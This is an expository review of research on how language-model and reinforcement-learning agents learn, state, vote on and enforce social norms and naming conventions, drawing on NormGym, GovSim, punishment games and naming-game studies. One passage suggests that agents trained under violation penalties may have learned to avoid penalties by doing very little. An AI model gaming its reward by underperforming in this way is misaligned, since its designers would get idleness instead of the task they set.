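Each car gets its own signal, either "stop" or "go". Suppose both get "stop" a third of the time, and otherwise one, chosen at random, gets "go" and the other gets "stop". A car with a "go" signal earns 4 by going and would earn only 3 by stopping, because the other car has a "stop" signal. When a car has a "stop" signal, the other is equally likely to stop or go. Its average payoff is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 if it stops and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 if it goes, so it gains nothing by disobeying.

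If both cars got "stop" more often than this, a car would do better by ignoring its signal. In general, if the cars never both get "go", they can both get "stop" at most 1/(1 + 2L) of the time, where L is the extra payoff from going while the other car stops. Here L is 1, so the limit is one third.

At this limit each car earns 2.67 on average, compared with 2 without signals if each stopped at random half the time. Each would earn 3 if both always stopped, but without sanctions each would then be tempted to go. A self-enforcing norm can therefore provide much of the benefit of cooperation, and sanctions are needed only for the rest. The larger the temptation L, the less often the signals can get both cars to stop without sanctions.

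### Tests with unfamiliar norms

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of learning from sanctions. It places a newcomer in a simulated community, such as a café or a clothing shop, where up to nine other agents mostly follow a hidden, arbitrary norm. The norm might be to stay off part of the floor or to queue in a zigzag. Any agent that breaks it is marked with a red X that everyone can see. The X appears automatically, so no agent sacrifices anything to enforce the norm, and the test covers only how the newcomer learns it.

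Li and colleagues trained standard reinforcement-learning agents from scratch for a million steps on each of the 50 norms. An agent succeeded in a test only if it completed both of its goals without breaking the norm, and the shortest route always broke it. Two versions of these agents succeeded in 8.0% and 12.7% of tests. Nearly all their successes came on norms about where agents may go, and on an unfamiliar floor plan the success rate of both versions fell to 2%. They had probably learned which squares to avoid on one map without learning the rule.

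The penalties also interfered with the agents' ordinary tasks. One version completed all its goals when trained without penalties for violations and collisions, but only 10.7% when trained with them. It may have learned to avoid penalties by doing very little. But these agents trained for only a million steps, a short run compared with that of Vinitsky and colleagues, and they had no classifier for sanctions. The results are therefore evidence against plain trial and error more than against the classifier.

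Designers can avoid the difficulty by writing the norm into the reward, so that agents don't have to discover it from others' reactions. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) does this in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. Agents trained only on the task coordinated poorly. Others received extra rewards for being predictable, aligning their values with the other side's and recognizing who had the advantage. They did about as well as language-model agents that followed the same principles.

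Language-model agents had only 200 steps to learn each norm. Four smaller models succeeded in 4% of tests or fewer, but the three strongest did better than the agents trained from scratch:

| | Success on the familiar floor plan | Success on a new floor plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm in advance | 90.7% | 88.7% |

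GPT-5.6 Sol's success more than doubled when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. Humans reached 88%, but this figure counts only the best of about four people on each of 25 norms, so a typical person probably did worse.

The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but kept the belief until it was penalized itself. A Bayesian learner would have dropped the belief much sooner, since unpunished violations are strong evidence against a norm.

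Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for choosing permitted actions and for judging whether other agents' actions broke the norm. The model's success rate on norms it hadn't been trained on rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still hardly revised its beliefs after observing other agents.

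## How language-model agents make and enforce norms

Language-model agents can propose a rule in words, so a group can adopt a norm before anyone has broken it. Suppose Agent 2 proposes that nobody take more than five credits a day from the store, and the other nine agree. Somebody then has to check how much each agent takes. If Agent 9 sees Agent 7 take eight credits, it can pay one credit to fine Agent 7. If Agent 9 doesn't fine Agent 7, Agent 4 might fine Agent 9. A metanorm is a norm that calls for punishing those who fail to punish.

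A group can get through some of these steps and not the others, so it helps to separate three things that researchers might mean when they report a norm:

- Agents state a norm when they propose it, agree to it or vote for it.
- They follow it when they behave differently because of it.
- They enforce it at a cost when some of them give something up to penalise violations.

All ten agents might vote for the five-credit limit and then each take eight credits the next morning. Or they might keep to the limit only because the program deducts any excess, so no agent has to give up anything to enforce it.

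CRSEC, which Ren and others built in 2024 on the Smallville environment, was an early attempt to take language-model agents through these steps. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, list its four modules as Creation & Representation, Spreading, Evaluation, and Compliance. These run from stating a norm to following it, with no separate module for sanctions. Gupta and colleagues find such simulations compelling but complain that the worlds are so detailed that it is hard to tell which mechanism produced a norm. Most later work uses much simpler worlds, usually with one shared resource.

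### Five agents and a lake

GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, is the best known of these. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, the program shows them every agent's catch, and they talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below five tons, the fish population collapses and cannot recover. A run lasts at most 12 months.

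If each agent takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 double to 100, so the group can go on like this forever. If four agents take 10 and the fifth takes 20, the remaining 40 tons double to only 80. To bring the lake back to 100 the month after, the agents have to leave 50 tons in it, so they can take only 30, or six each. Compared with taking 10 tons every month, the greedy agent is six tons ahead after two months and each of the others is four tons behind. If all five take 20, the lake is empty in the first month.

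Piatti and colleagues also wrote two versions with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories on a river, and ran each five times per model.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
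| Eight others | 0 of 15 each | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Most of the weaker models emptied the lake in the first month, before the agents could talk, which points to poor individual foresight more than a failure to form a norm. When Piatti and colleagues tested agents alone, even the best model chose a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer.

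In GovSim, talking helped the four best models. Without it, agents overused the resource by 22% (the paper's introduction says 21%). In most conversations, agents agreed on a catch limit at or below the sustainable level, and in the better runs they followed this norm. They hardly enforced it. GovSim gives them no way to fine anyone, and only about 1% of their remarks fell into a category that covers both excuses and punishment.

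The researchers tested how robust the norm was by letting four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months and then adding a newcomer that cared only about its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and then cut back after the others talked to it. Persuasion can evidently work on a selfish agent, though not reliably.

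A single added sentence had a larger effect, raising survival by four months on average across models. It warned agents that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the stock would shrink the following month. Piatti and colleagues based it on universalization, the moral test of considering what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave agents the sustainable limit, already calculated, and that number may have helped them more than the moral principle.

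*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three to five runs per set-up and found the same pattern of successes and failures. It also tested DeepSeek-V3, whose agents kept fish in the lake for all 12 months and caught nearly the maximum. GPT-4o mini's agents took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month, but with the extra sentence they caught the maximum every month.

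Other runs mixed the models. When one GPT-4o mini agent fished with four DeepSeek agents, it overfished at first, then promised to stick to 10 tons "if everyone else does the same". The fish stock lasted the full year in all of those runs. With two GPT-4o mini agents, it lasted the year in one run in three, and with three, it collapsed in the first month. One GPT-4o mini agent fishing with four GPT-4-turbo agents also led to collapse, after about four months. A majority that fishes sustainably can therefore bring an overfishing agent into line, but only if the stock survives until the agents can discuss it.

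Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up and somebody has to take it out, but kept what they describe as the same mathematical structure. Nearly every model now lasted the year, including several that had used up the fish in a month or two. Agents in the house sometimes proposed taking turns, which the fishing agents never did. Curvo and colleagues suspect that the models had learned the idea of a rota from human writing about chores. If so, the agents were recalling an existing norm more than developing a new one.

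### Laws and votes

Models have improved since, though not evenly. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put eight newer models in a harsher version of the fishery, in which each agent also needs seven tons a round to survive. An agent can save any surplus, but it starves if it runs short and has no savings. When fish were plentiful, all five GPT-5.4 Mini groups got through 12 rounds without anyone starving, as did three of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 groups. All five Claude Haiku 4.5 groups wiped out the fish, on average in the third round. The two GPT models were small versions (Mini and Nano), so the results may understate what the strongest models can do.

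Half the groups could also make laws. An agent writes a law as a short computer program, which might cap catches, set up a common fund or expel a member. The system tests the law on a copy of the world and shows the voters what it would change. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round. Rehm compared groups with and without laws in three environments, running each combination 40 times. Five agents together need 35 tons a round.

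| Environment | Sustainable catch at its lowest | Runs without starvation, no laws | Runs without starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 tons | 52.5% | 75% |
| Tight | 32.5 tons | 5% | 5% |
| Scarce | 28 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-government seems to have helped when there was enough for everyone, but the gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. It also varied by model. Haiku's successes rose from zero to four out of five runs, while Mistral Small 4's fell from three to one.

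Under scarcity, the obstacle was getting expulsions through a vote. A full lake could still have fed four agents at seven tons each, so the group had to shrink or find food elsewhere. Across all three environments, 17% of proposed laws had a preview that named someone to expel, but only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of catch limits. Many expulsion proposals also went further than necessary. In the scarce environment, 91 of the 118 such proposals tried to remove two or more agents at once, and only one of the 91 passed.

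Support for an expulsion law depended heavily on how the ballot presented it. Rehm took one such law from one of the runs and asked all eight models to vote on slightly different versions. When the preview named the agent that would be expelled, 8% of votes were in favour. When the law would expel someone only in a later round, so that the preview showed nobody leaving, 55% were in favour. Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the difference, since two thirds of the voters who saw the usual summary of the delayed law mentioned the removal when they explained their vote.

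Votes also depended on the motives assigned in the prompt. In another set of ballots, agents in the scarce environment accepted their own expulsion 34% of the time when the prompt had no extra note. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The lack of a required procedure also deterred agents more than the prospect of a death. Support for expelling someone else fell by 28 percentage points when the prompt said that expulsion required evidence and a prior warning, but by only 10 when it said that the expelled agent would not survive. Votes like these are weak evidence of any settled view about sacrifice.

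Three changes to the scarce environment help show where the difficulty lies. Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all 11 successful groups had expelled members. Starting the group with a common fund of 100 tons also raised the share to 27.5%, but in ten of those 11 groups all five agents survived, because they voted to share out the fund. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the share only to 15%, which could be chance. The single ruler also passed fewer laws than the voters had, so removing the vote didn't by itself produce better government.

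These laws, like the ones in Emergence World, are norms that agents state and vote on. Once a law passes, the program carries it out, so no agent has to give anything up to enforce it. The experiment therefore gives evidence about what groups will agree to, but not about whether agents would keep to a limit enforced only by their neighbours' disapproval.

### When agents don't know the payoffs

In GovSim, agents are told how fast the fish recover. Gupta and colleagues worry that a language model may then recall the textbook answer to a familiar dilemma without learning anything from the group. In their version of the fishery, agents get no payoff table and aren't told how their actions affect the stock. They have to infer both from the stock, their own recent results, a sample of other agents' results and the group's current norm.

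Each agent chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and catches αeR, where R is the current stock and α is the efficiency of fishing. The same effort brings in less as the lake empties. If R⁺ is the stock after fishing, it grows before the next round by

rR⁺(1 − R⁺/K)

where K is the most the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full. With K = 100 and a stock of 50, it is 25r, or 5 tons in the "harsh" environment (r = 0.2) and 15 in the "rich" one (r = 0.6). Every agent also eats a fixed amount each round and starves if its savings run out. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first agent starves, so a group can fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

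After fishing, the agents go through three social steps:

1. Each reads a summary of what a few others did and may punish one of them. Punishing costs the punisher something and costs the target a penalty.
2. Each sees how well others have done and can change its own approach. The researchers call this social learning.
3. Each proposes a norm in a sentence or two, and the group votes. All agents receive the winning text in the next round and judge for themselves who has complied.

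Gupta and colleagues tested seven models in both environments. They started the agents with selfish beliefs (such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant"), altruistic ones ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or a mixture, and ran each combination ten times for up to 50 rounds.

In the rich environment, the choice of model accounted for about 28% of the variation in survival and the starting beliefs for 2%. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups lasted about 30 rounds whatever their starting beliefs, because they settled early on cautious catches and kept to them. Altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes starved while the lake was still healthy, because they followed a norm that was bad for them. In the harsh environment, altruistic beliefs helped groups of larger models, while groups of smaller models collapsed early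 regardless of their beliefs.

To find out which steps mattered, the researchers removed social learning, the vote, or both, using three of the models. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for social learning alone and 27.1 for the vote alone. The paper gives no average for groups with both, but its other averages imply about 23 if every condition had the same number of runs, as the published statistics suggest. On average, voting helped, and watching successful neighbours didn't add to the benefit. This makes sense in a fishery, where the agent that does best in the short run is often one that overfishes.

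Voting didn't help every model, though. With the vote alone, GPT-4o groups lasted only 16.7 rounds, about as long as the average group with neither step, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3.

The experiment shows that agents stated norms and that sharing one often changed how they fished. It shows much less about enforcement. Gupta and colleagues tested punishment by switching it off after 15 rounds, and cooperation then collapsed faster, but they did this with ten simple rule-based agents. All the language-model groups they compared could punish, so their survival can't be attributed to punishment, although the paper lists it among the causes of cooperation.

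### Paying to punish

In the 1980s, Axelrod proposed the metanorm, a norm of punishing those who let cheats off, because punishing cheats leaves the punisher worse off and everyone would rather leave it to others. In his norms game, each simulated agent has a level of boldness, which makes it more likely to cheat, and a level of vengefulness, which makes it more likely to punish cheats. The more successful agents' traits spread. According to *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, vengeful agents first drove boldness down. In some runs, vengefulness then became rare and boldness recovered, and two of the five runs ended with nearly everyone bold and nobody vengeful. When the metanorm was added, every run ended with high vengefulness and almost no cheating.

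In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) had seven GPT-4 agents play a version of this game in conversation. Each agent takes a test, scoring about 50 points if it is honest and about 30 more if it cheats. The program announces the scores, which reveal who cheated, and the agents discuss them. During the discussion, any agent can give up 20 points to take 90 from another. An agent therefore gains by cheating if it expects, on average, less than one punishment for every three times it cheats (30/90).

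These agents enforced norms even though doing so left them worse off, but their prompts set how vengeful and bold each one was on a scale of one to seven. Punishment was common only in groups with high levels of both traits, which is roughly the behavior the prompts specified. Even in those groups, the amount of punishment varied a lot over ten repetitions, from one in which everybody punished everybody to two in which nobody punished at all.

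The paper describes a kind of enforcement that protected a norm of cheating. Its abstract claims something closer to the opposite, that the agents developed norms for punishing those who don't punish cheats. In repetitions where nearly every agent cheated, the others punished agents that had punished a cheat, because they thought these agents were disturbing the peace. In some other repetitions, an agent that had cheated retaliated on behalf of another cheat. Nobody had written this enforcement into the prompts.

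Similar starting personalities can also lead to different norms. Horiguchi and colleagues described agents' personalities in short texts instead of numbers, let the descriptions of higher-scoring agents spread, and had the model reword them as they spread. After 40 generations, no one cheated in two of the five trials, but a large share of members still cheated in another.

Boyd and Richerson reached a more general conclusion with a mathematical model in "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" (1992). Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues adapted CRSEC's version of Smallville in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) to test whether language-model agents would behave as the model predicts. They used the diner's dilemma, in which friends split a restaurant bill equally. Suppose there are four friends, and the premium meal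 costs 20 more than the budget one but is worth only 8 more to the person eating it. Ordering it adds 5 to each share, so whoever orders it gains 3. If all four order it, each pays 20 more for a meal worth only 8 more.

Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B ate in two groups of four. The prompt gave each one of four strategies:

- Cooperator-punishers order the budget meal and punish anyone who doesn't.
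- Easy-going cooperators order the budget meal and never punish.
- Reluctant cooperators order the premium meal until someone punishes them, then switch to the budget meal for good.
- Moralists do what cooperator-punishers do, and also punish agents that fail to punish.

After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random and might adopt that agent's strategy. With the researchers' settings, the probability of adopting it was 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much more the other agent had earned. This probability is 0.88 if the other agent earned two points more and 0.12 if it earned two points less.

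Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tried two starting mixtures and three descriptions of the cost of punishment, with one simulation of ten meals for each combination.

| Cost to target and punisher | Start with 3 moralists, 2 reluctant cooperators | Start with 2 moralists, 3 reluctant cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | Reluctant cooperators take over by the second meal | Reluctant cooperators take over |
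| 3 and 1 | Moralists and cooperator-punishers coexist | Moralists take over |
| 6 and 1 | Moralists take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers coexist |

Both mixtures also included two cooperator-punishers and one easy-going cooperator. The clearest pattern is that punishment failed when the prompt didn't state its cost. The researchers suggest that the model chose penalties too small to make a premium meal unprofitable. With stated costs, punishing strategies displaced the others in all four simulations, which fits Boyd and Richerson's prediction, though each combination was simulated only once.

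The simulation is weak evidence that language-model agents will choose to punish others when doing so lowers their own payoff. The prompts told some agents to punish, and they did; a formula in the program then determined which strategies spread. The same formula explains why moralists and cooperator-punishers sometimes coexist. Once everyone orders the budget meal and nobody needs punishing, the two earn the same, so an agent that compares itself with one of the other kind switches half the time. Moralists can then disappear from the population by chance, and the loss would show only when someone orders the premium meal and the remaining agents do not punish it.

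## How a population settles on one convention

Before agents can use a word like "amber" to request a loan, they have to settle on it. Any word would do, but each agent deals with only one other at a time and can't see what the rest are using.

### The naming game

Researchers study this problem with the naming game. In the version they mostly use with language-model agents, the program repeats four steps:

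1. It picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a name from the same list of W names, without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain points. If not, both lose points.
4. Each agent adds the two choices and the result to its memory, which holds only its last H interactions.

An agent's points depend only on whether it matches its current partner, not on agreement across the group. The names don't refer to anything, unlike in description games, where the partner has to work out which object an agent means.

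Suppose four agents choose between "amber" and "violet", and each remembers its last three interactions. Each agent's first choice is random. After that, it uses the word that most of its remembered partners used, or its latest partner's word if there is a tie.

| Meeting | Choices | Result | What the two would say next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 amber, Agent 2 amber | Match | Both amber |
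| 2 | Agent 3 violet, Agent 4 violet | Match | Both violet |
| 3 | Agent 1 amber, Agent 3 violet | Mismatch | Agent 1 violet, Agent 3 amber |
| 4 | Agent 2 amber, Agent 3 amber | Match | Both amber |
| 5 | Agent 1 violet, Agent 2 amber | Mismatch | Both amber |
| 6 | Agent 3 amber, Agent 4 violet | Mismatch | Both amber |

All four agents now use "amber" and will keep using it. But if Agent 1 had met Agent 4 in the fourth meeting, they would have matched on "violet", and equivalent pairings in the last two meetings would have made "violet" the group's word.

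The agents need some memory for this to work. If they remembered only their last interaction, a mismatched pair would swap words, as Agents 1 and 3 did in the third meeting, and the number of agents using each word would never change.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the naming game with Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024. Each population had 24 agents running on the same model. The agents chose from ten letters and remembered their last five interactions. Each agent gained 100 points when its choice matched its partner's and lost 50 when it didn't.

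The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2, asks what Player 1 should choose, and never mentions a larger group. It lists the letters in a new random order each time, so agents can't coordinate by always taking the first one.

Populations of all four models reached consensus, and all but those of Llama 2 did so by population round 15. In the group's later papers, a population round is as many interactions as there are agents. If it means the same here, 15 rounds are 360 interactions, or 30 per agent. At first, the agents rarely matched and several letters were about equally common. Then one letter quickly took over. Llama 3 populations also reached consensus with 200 agents and with all 26 letters of the alphabet. Larger populations took about as many rounds as smaller ones, so each agent needed roughly the same number of interactions.

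### Where collective bias comes from

When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, their populations always settled on "A", which individual agents strongly preferred from the start. This is an individual bias, whereas a collective bias is a group's tendency to settle on one option beyond any preference its members show when tested alone.

Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, to look for collective bias. In all four models, agents with an empty memory showed no statistically significant preference between the letters. Yet all 40 Llama 3 runs ended on M, as did all 40 Llama 3.1 runs and 36 of the 40 Llama 2 runs. With Claude, 26 runs ended on M and 14 on Q. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so the evidence of a collective bias in Claude is weak.

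Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 through its agents' first few choices. After a match in the first interaction, an agent kept the same letter 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. (The published table has a misprint in one of the probabilities behind the second figure, giving 0.0951 instead of the preprint's 0.951.) The two letters were still almost even among second choices, with M making up 48.7%.

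The bias appears in the third choice. The table shows how often an agent chose its latest partner's letter.

| First two interactions | Latest partner chose M | Latest partner chose Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, then mismatch | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Match, then mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Mismatch, then match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Match, then match | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Each row compares two histories that are identical except that Q and M are swapped. An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same percentage in both columns. Llama 3.1 agents were more likely to follow a partner to M than to Q in every row, and the gap was wide after two mismatches. Averaged over the eight histories, they chose M 56.3% of the time. Other agents then encounter M more often, match on it more often, and become even more likely to choose it.

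Training the model to follow instructions doesn't seem to be the cause. Ashery and colleagues repeated the test on a version of Llama 3.1 without this training, using two random strings that it chose about equally often at first. By the second interaction, it chose one of them 63% of the time.

The individual model treats mirrored histories unequally, although the term "collective bias" can suggest that the bias exists only in the group. A researcher could find this unequal treatment by showing one agent a made-up history. Interaction in the group gives agents such histories and amplifies small differences.

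With two names and a memory of up to five interactions, an agent can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different histories. In a follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extracted a model's probability of choosing each name after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate whole populations. The results closely matched simulations that prompted the model at every step. Tests on a single model can therefore predict a collective bias, as long as they cover the model's choices after various histories and not just its first choice.

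### Overturning a convention

A committed minority is a set of agents that always use one option, whatever the others do. Ashery and colleagues started with populations in full agreement on one letter, with each agent's memory filled with that letter. They then added committed agents that always chose the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that would convert the rest.

A simple calculation shows why a minority can be enough. Suppose a share p of a large population always says "violet", and every other agent says whatever most of its last five partners said. If a share x of all choices are currently "violet", an ordinary agent has heard it from at least three of five partners with probability

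f(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵

Once the agents have refreshed their memories, the share of "violet" choices is p + (1 − p)f(x). If 10% of the agents are committed, the "violet" share rises from 10% to about 11% and stops there. If 20% are committed, it rises from 20% to 25%, 28% and 31%, and keeps rising until everyone says "violet". The tipping point is a committed share of about 16.5%.

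The agents in this calculation treat both words alike. Language-model agents often don't, so how many committed agents it takes depends on which letter they are trying to displace:

| Model and population size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 48 agents | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1, 24 agents | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24 agents | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
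| Llama 2, 24 agents | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold of zero for Llama 3.1 means a population that starts out agreeing on Q switches to M without any committed agents. The 67% for Llama 2 is a majority. Claude's equal thresholds fit its weak preference between the letters, and they are close to the 25% that experiments with human groups have found.

These numbers are rough. The Llama 3 figures come from three runs per letter, with agents that remembered only three interactions. The figures for the other three models come from ten runs, in which the committed agents had to succeed within 30 population rounds. With more time, fewer committed agents might have been enough.

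### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint and colleagues used their method to compare populations of very different sizes, typically with 1,000 runs for each. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and the Qwen model QwQ-32B on 11 pairs of words from a benchmark of social stereotypes, such as "her" and "his".

Larger populations were more likely to settle on the favoured word. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the population increased in steps. Above a certain size, every run that reached consensus ended on the same word. That size ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

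Larger groups are more predictable because chance averages out before they settle on a word. Suppose each agent independently chooses M with probability 0.563, the average from the third interaction above. Among 24 choices, Q will outnumber M about one time in five. Among 1,000 choices, this will happen less than once in 10,000 tries. An early run of luck can therefore lead a small group to settle on the weaker word.

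For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replace chance with an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents that currently have history k. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼP_k(i, j)

The first term covers agents that leave history k after a new interaction, and the second covers agents that arrive at it. Agents with histories i and j meet in proportion to xᵢxⱼ, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the agent with history i then has history k. All agents start with empty memories, so the equation always starts from the same point and leads to the same outcome. In a few cases that outcome isn't a consensus. With "less" and "more", large Llama populations never settled, because small deviations from agreement on either word grow.

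Group size can also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay". Populations of different models can also converge on opposite words even when their individual agents have almost identical first preferences. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his". Testing only the first preferences of individual agents would have missed both results.

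### Who meets whom

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the same simulated agents on networks, where each could meet only the agents it was linked to. They tested populations of 1,000 to 100,000.

Populations mostly took longer to reach consensus on sparse networks. When each agent had four links, Qwen populations took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as when any two agents could meet, depending on the word pair. With 16 links per agent, they never took more than 1.8 times as long. GPT-4o and Phi populations also slowed down on sparse networks, but Llama populations showed no consistent pattern and were sometimes faster.

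The network rarely changed which word won. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, 40 favoured the same word on every network. Both exceptions used GPT-4o. In one, agents chose between "she" and "he", and populations of 100,000 always settled on "she" when everyone could meet but always on "he" when each agent was linked to only four others. The reversal was less complete in smaller populations, where chance has more effect, so chance is not a good explanation for it.

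The network mattered more for committed minorities. In the most unequal network, most agents had few links and a few agents, called hubs, had dozens. Passaro and colleagues measured the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention in populations of 10,000. The median was 3% when the committed agents were at the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they were in the positions with the fewest links.

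A likely reason is that better-connected agents take part in more interactions. In each round, an agent with k links takes part in an average of 2k/8.64 interactions, where 8.64 is the average number of links. That is about 13 interactions for an agent with 55 links and about one for an agent with four. By this calculation, the committed agents make between 16% and 18% of all choices in each of the three placements. The strength of a committed minority may therefore depend mainly on how often other agents interact with it, and only indirectly on its size.

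### How much agents remember

Flint's and Passaro's agents all remembered five interactions. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, varied memory as well as the network. Their 16 agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose from ten letters, and remembered two, five or ten interactions, depending on the run. Each agent had three neighbours. In four of the eight networks, any agent could reach any other through a few links. The other four, which the paper calls centralized, were more clustered, with longer paths between agents. Each combination of network and memory length was run 18 times, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 interactions each.

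Most runs narrowed the ten letters to a few, but only a minority reached a single letter within the first 400 interactions. Agents can match most of their partners without the whole group agreeing. If one cluster uses M and another uses Q, mismatches occur only where the clusters meet. Agents that linked different parts of a network did match less often than others in the same network.

Longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network, but it slowed settling in the less clustered networks and sped it up in the clustered ones. When memory rose from two to ten, the time for the number of letters in use to settle rose from 419 interactions to 615 in the less clustered networks and fell from 926 to 190 in the clustered ones. The clustered groups settled faster because each neighbourhood quickly settled on its own letter, so the whole group did not agree any sooner. Developers who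 want a whole group to agree may therefore do better with short memories and few clusters, though this evidence comes from one model and small groups.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also tested which of two simple rules better predicts an agent's choices. In fictitious play, an agent assumes that partners will keep choosing as they have recently. If a share b of its remembered partners chose a letter, that letter's expected payoff is 100b − 50(1 − b), which is highest for the most common letter. In reinforcement learning, an agent prefers the letter that has earned it the most per use. Fictitious play predicted the agents' choices better at every memory length. The four agents in the worked example essentially follow fictitious play.

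### Fixed message formats

Agents in these games answer with only a letter or word. In *SIGN*, a two-page student abstract, Zhang and Woisetschläger (2026) compared free-text messages with a fixed format containing only a labelled name. Populations of 12 or 24 agents running on Phi-3 Mini, a small model, chose from 12 names over 300 rounds.

The paper reports that the fixed format raised agreement by up to 5.8 times, but the agents in that comparison also differed in memory. Agents that used the format and remembered ten interactions had the best result with the format, 0.639, while the baseline agents, which wrote free text and had no memory, reached 0.111. Free-text agents that remembered ten interactions reached 0.333, so the format by itself roughly doubled agreement.

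Even that gain may not come entirely from better coordination, because the program can extract a name from each message more reliably when the format is fixed. Agreement also stayed far from complete, and each set-up had only three runs. Still, a fixed format takes almost no effort to add, and the populations that used it reached 50% agreement with about a tenth of the text.

### Could the models be reciting the answer?

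The most serious objection to these experiments is that they test language models on material from the models' training data, a problem called data leakage. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents in Ashery and colleagues' study may only have reproduced what they had learned about coordination games.

Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the game's description, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg think disguising the names would not help, because a model could still recognise the structure of the game. They would prefer a completely new game, but admit that it would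 be hard to invent one that is also of research interest.

Barrie and Törnberg also object to the program. In the classic naming game with hand-coded agents, each agent keeps a list of words and deletes all but one after a match. They write that the code for the language-model version also contains this rule, which would make later matches more likely and the result trivial.

Later the same year, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defended the deletion rule as a standard part of the game in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). Their later work with Flint and colleagues is a better answer, because its simulated agents have only a memory of recent interactions, with no rule that deletes words, and most of the populations still reach consensus.

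Ashery and colleagues address data leakage by pointing out that the models misunderstood the experiment. When asked whether they faced one player or a population, every model tested always answered one player. The models also recommended sticking with the first name that worked, which would prevent a population from agreeing. In the worked example, Agents 1 and 2 would stay with "amber" forever and Agents 3 and 4 with "violet". The agents in the experiment must have behaved more flexibly than that.

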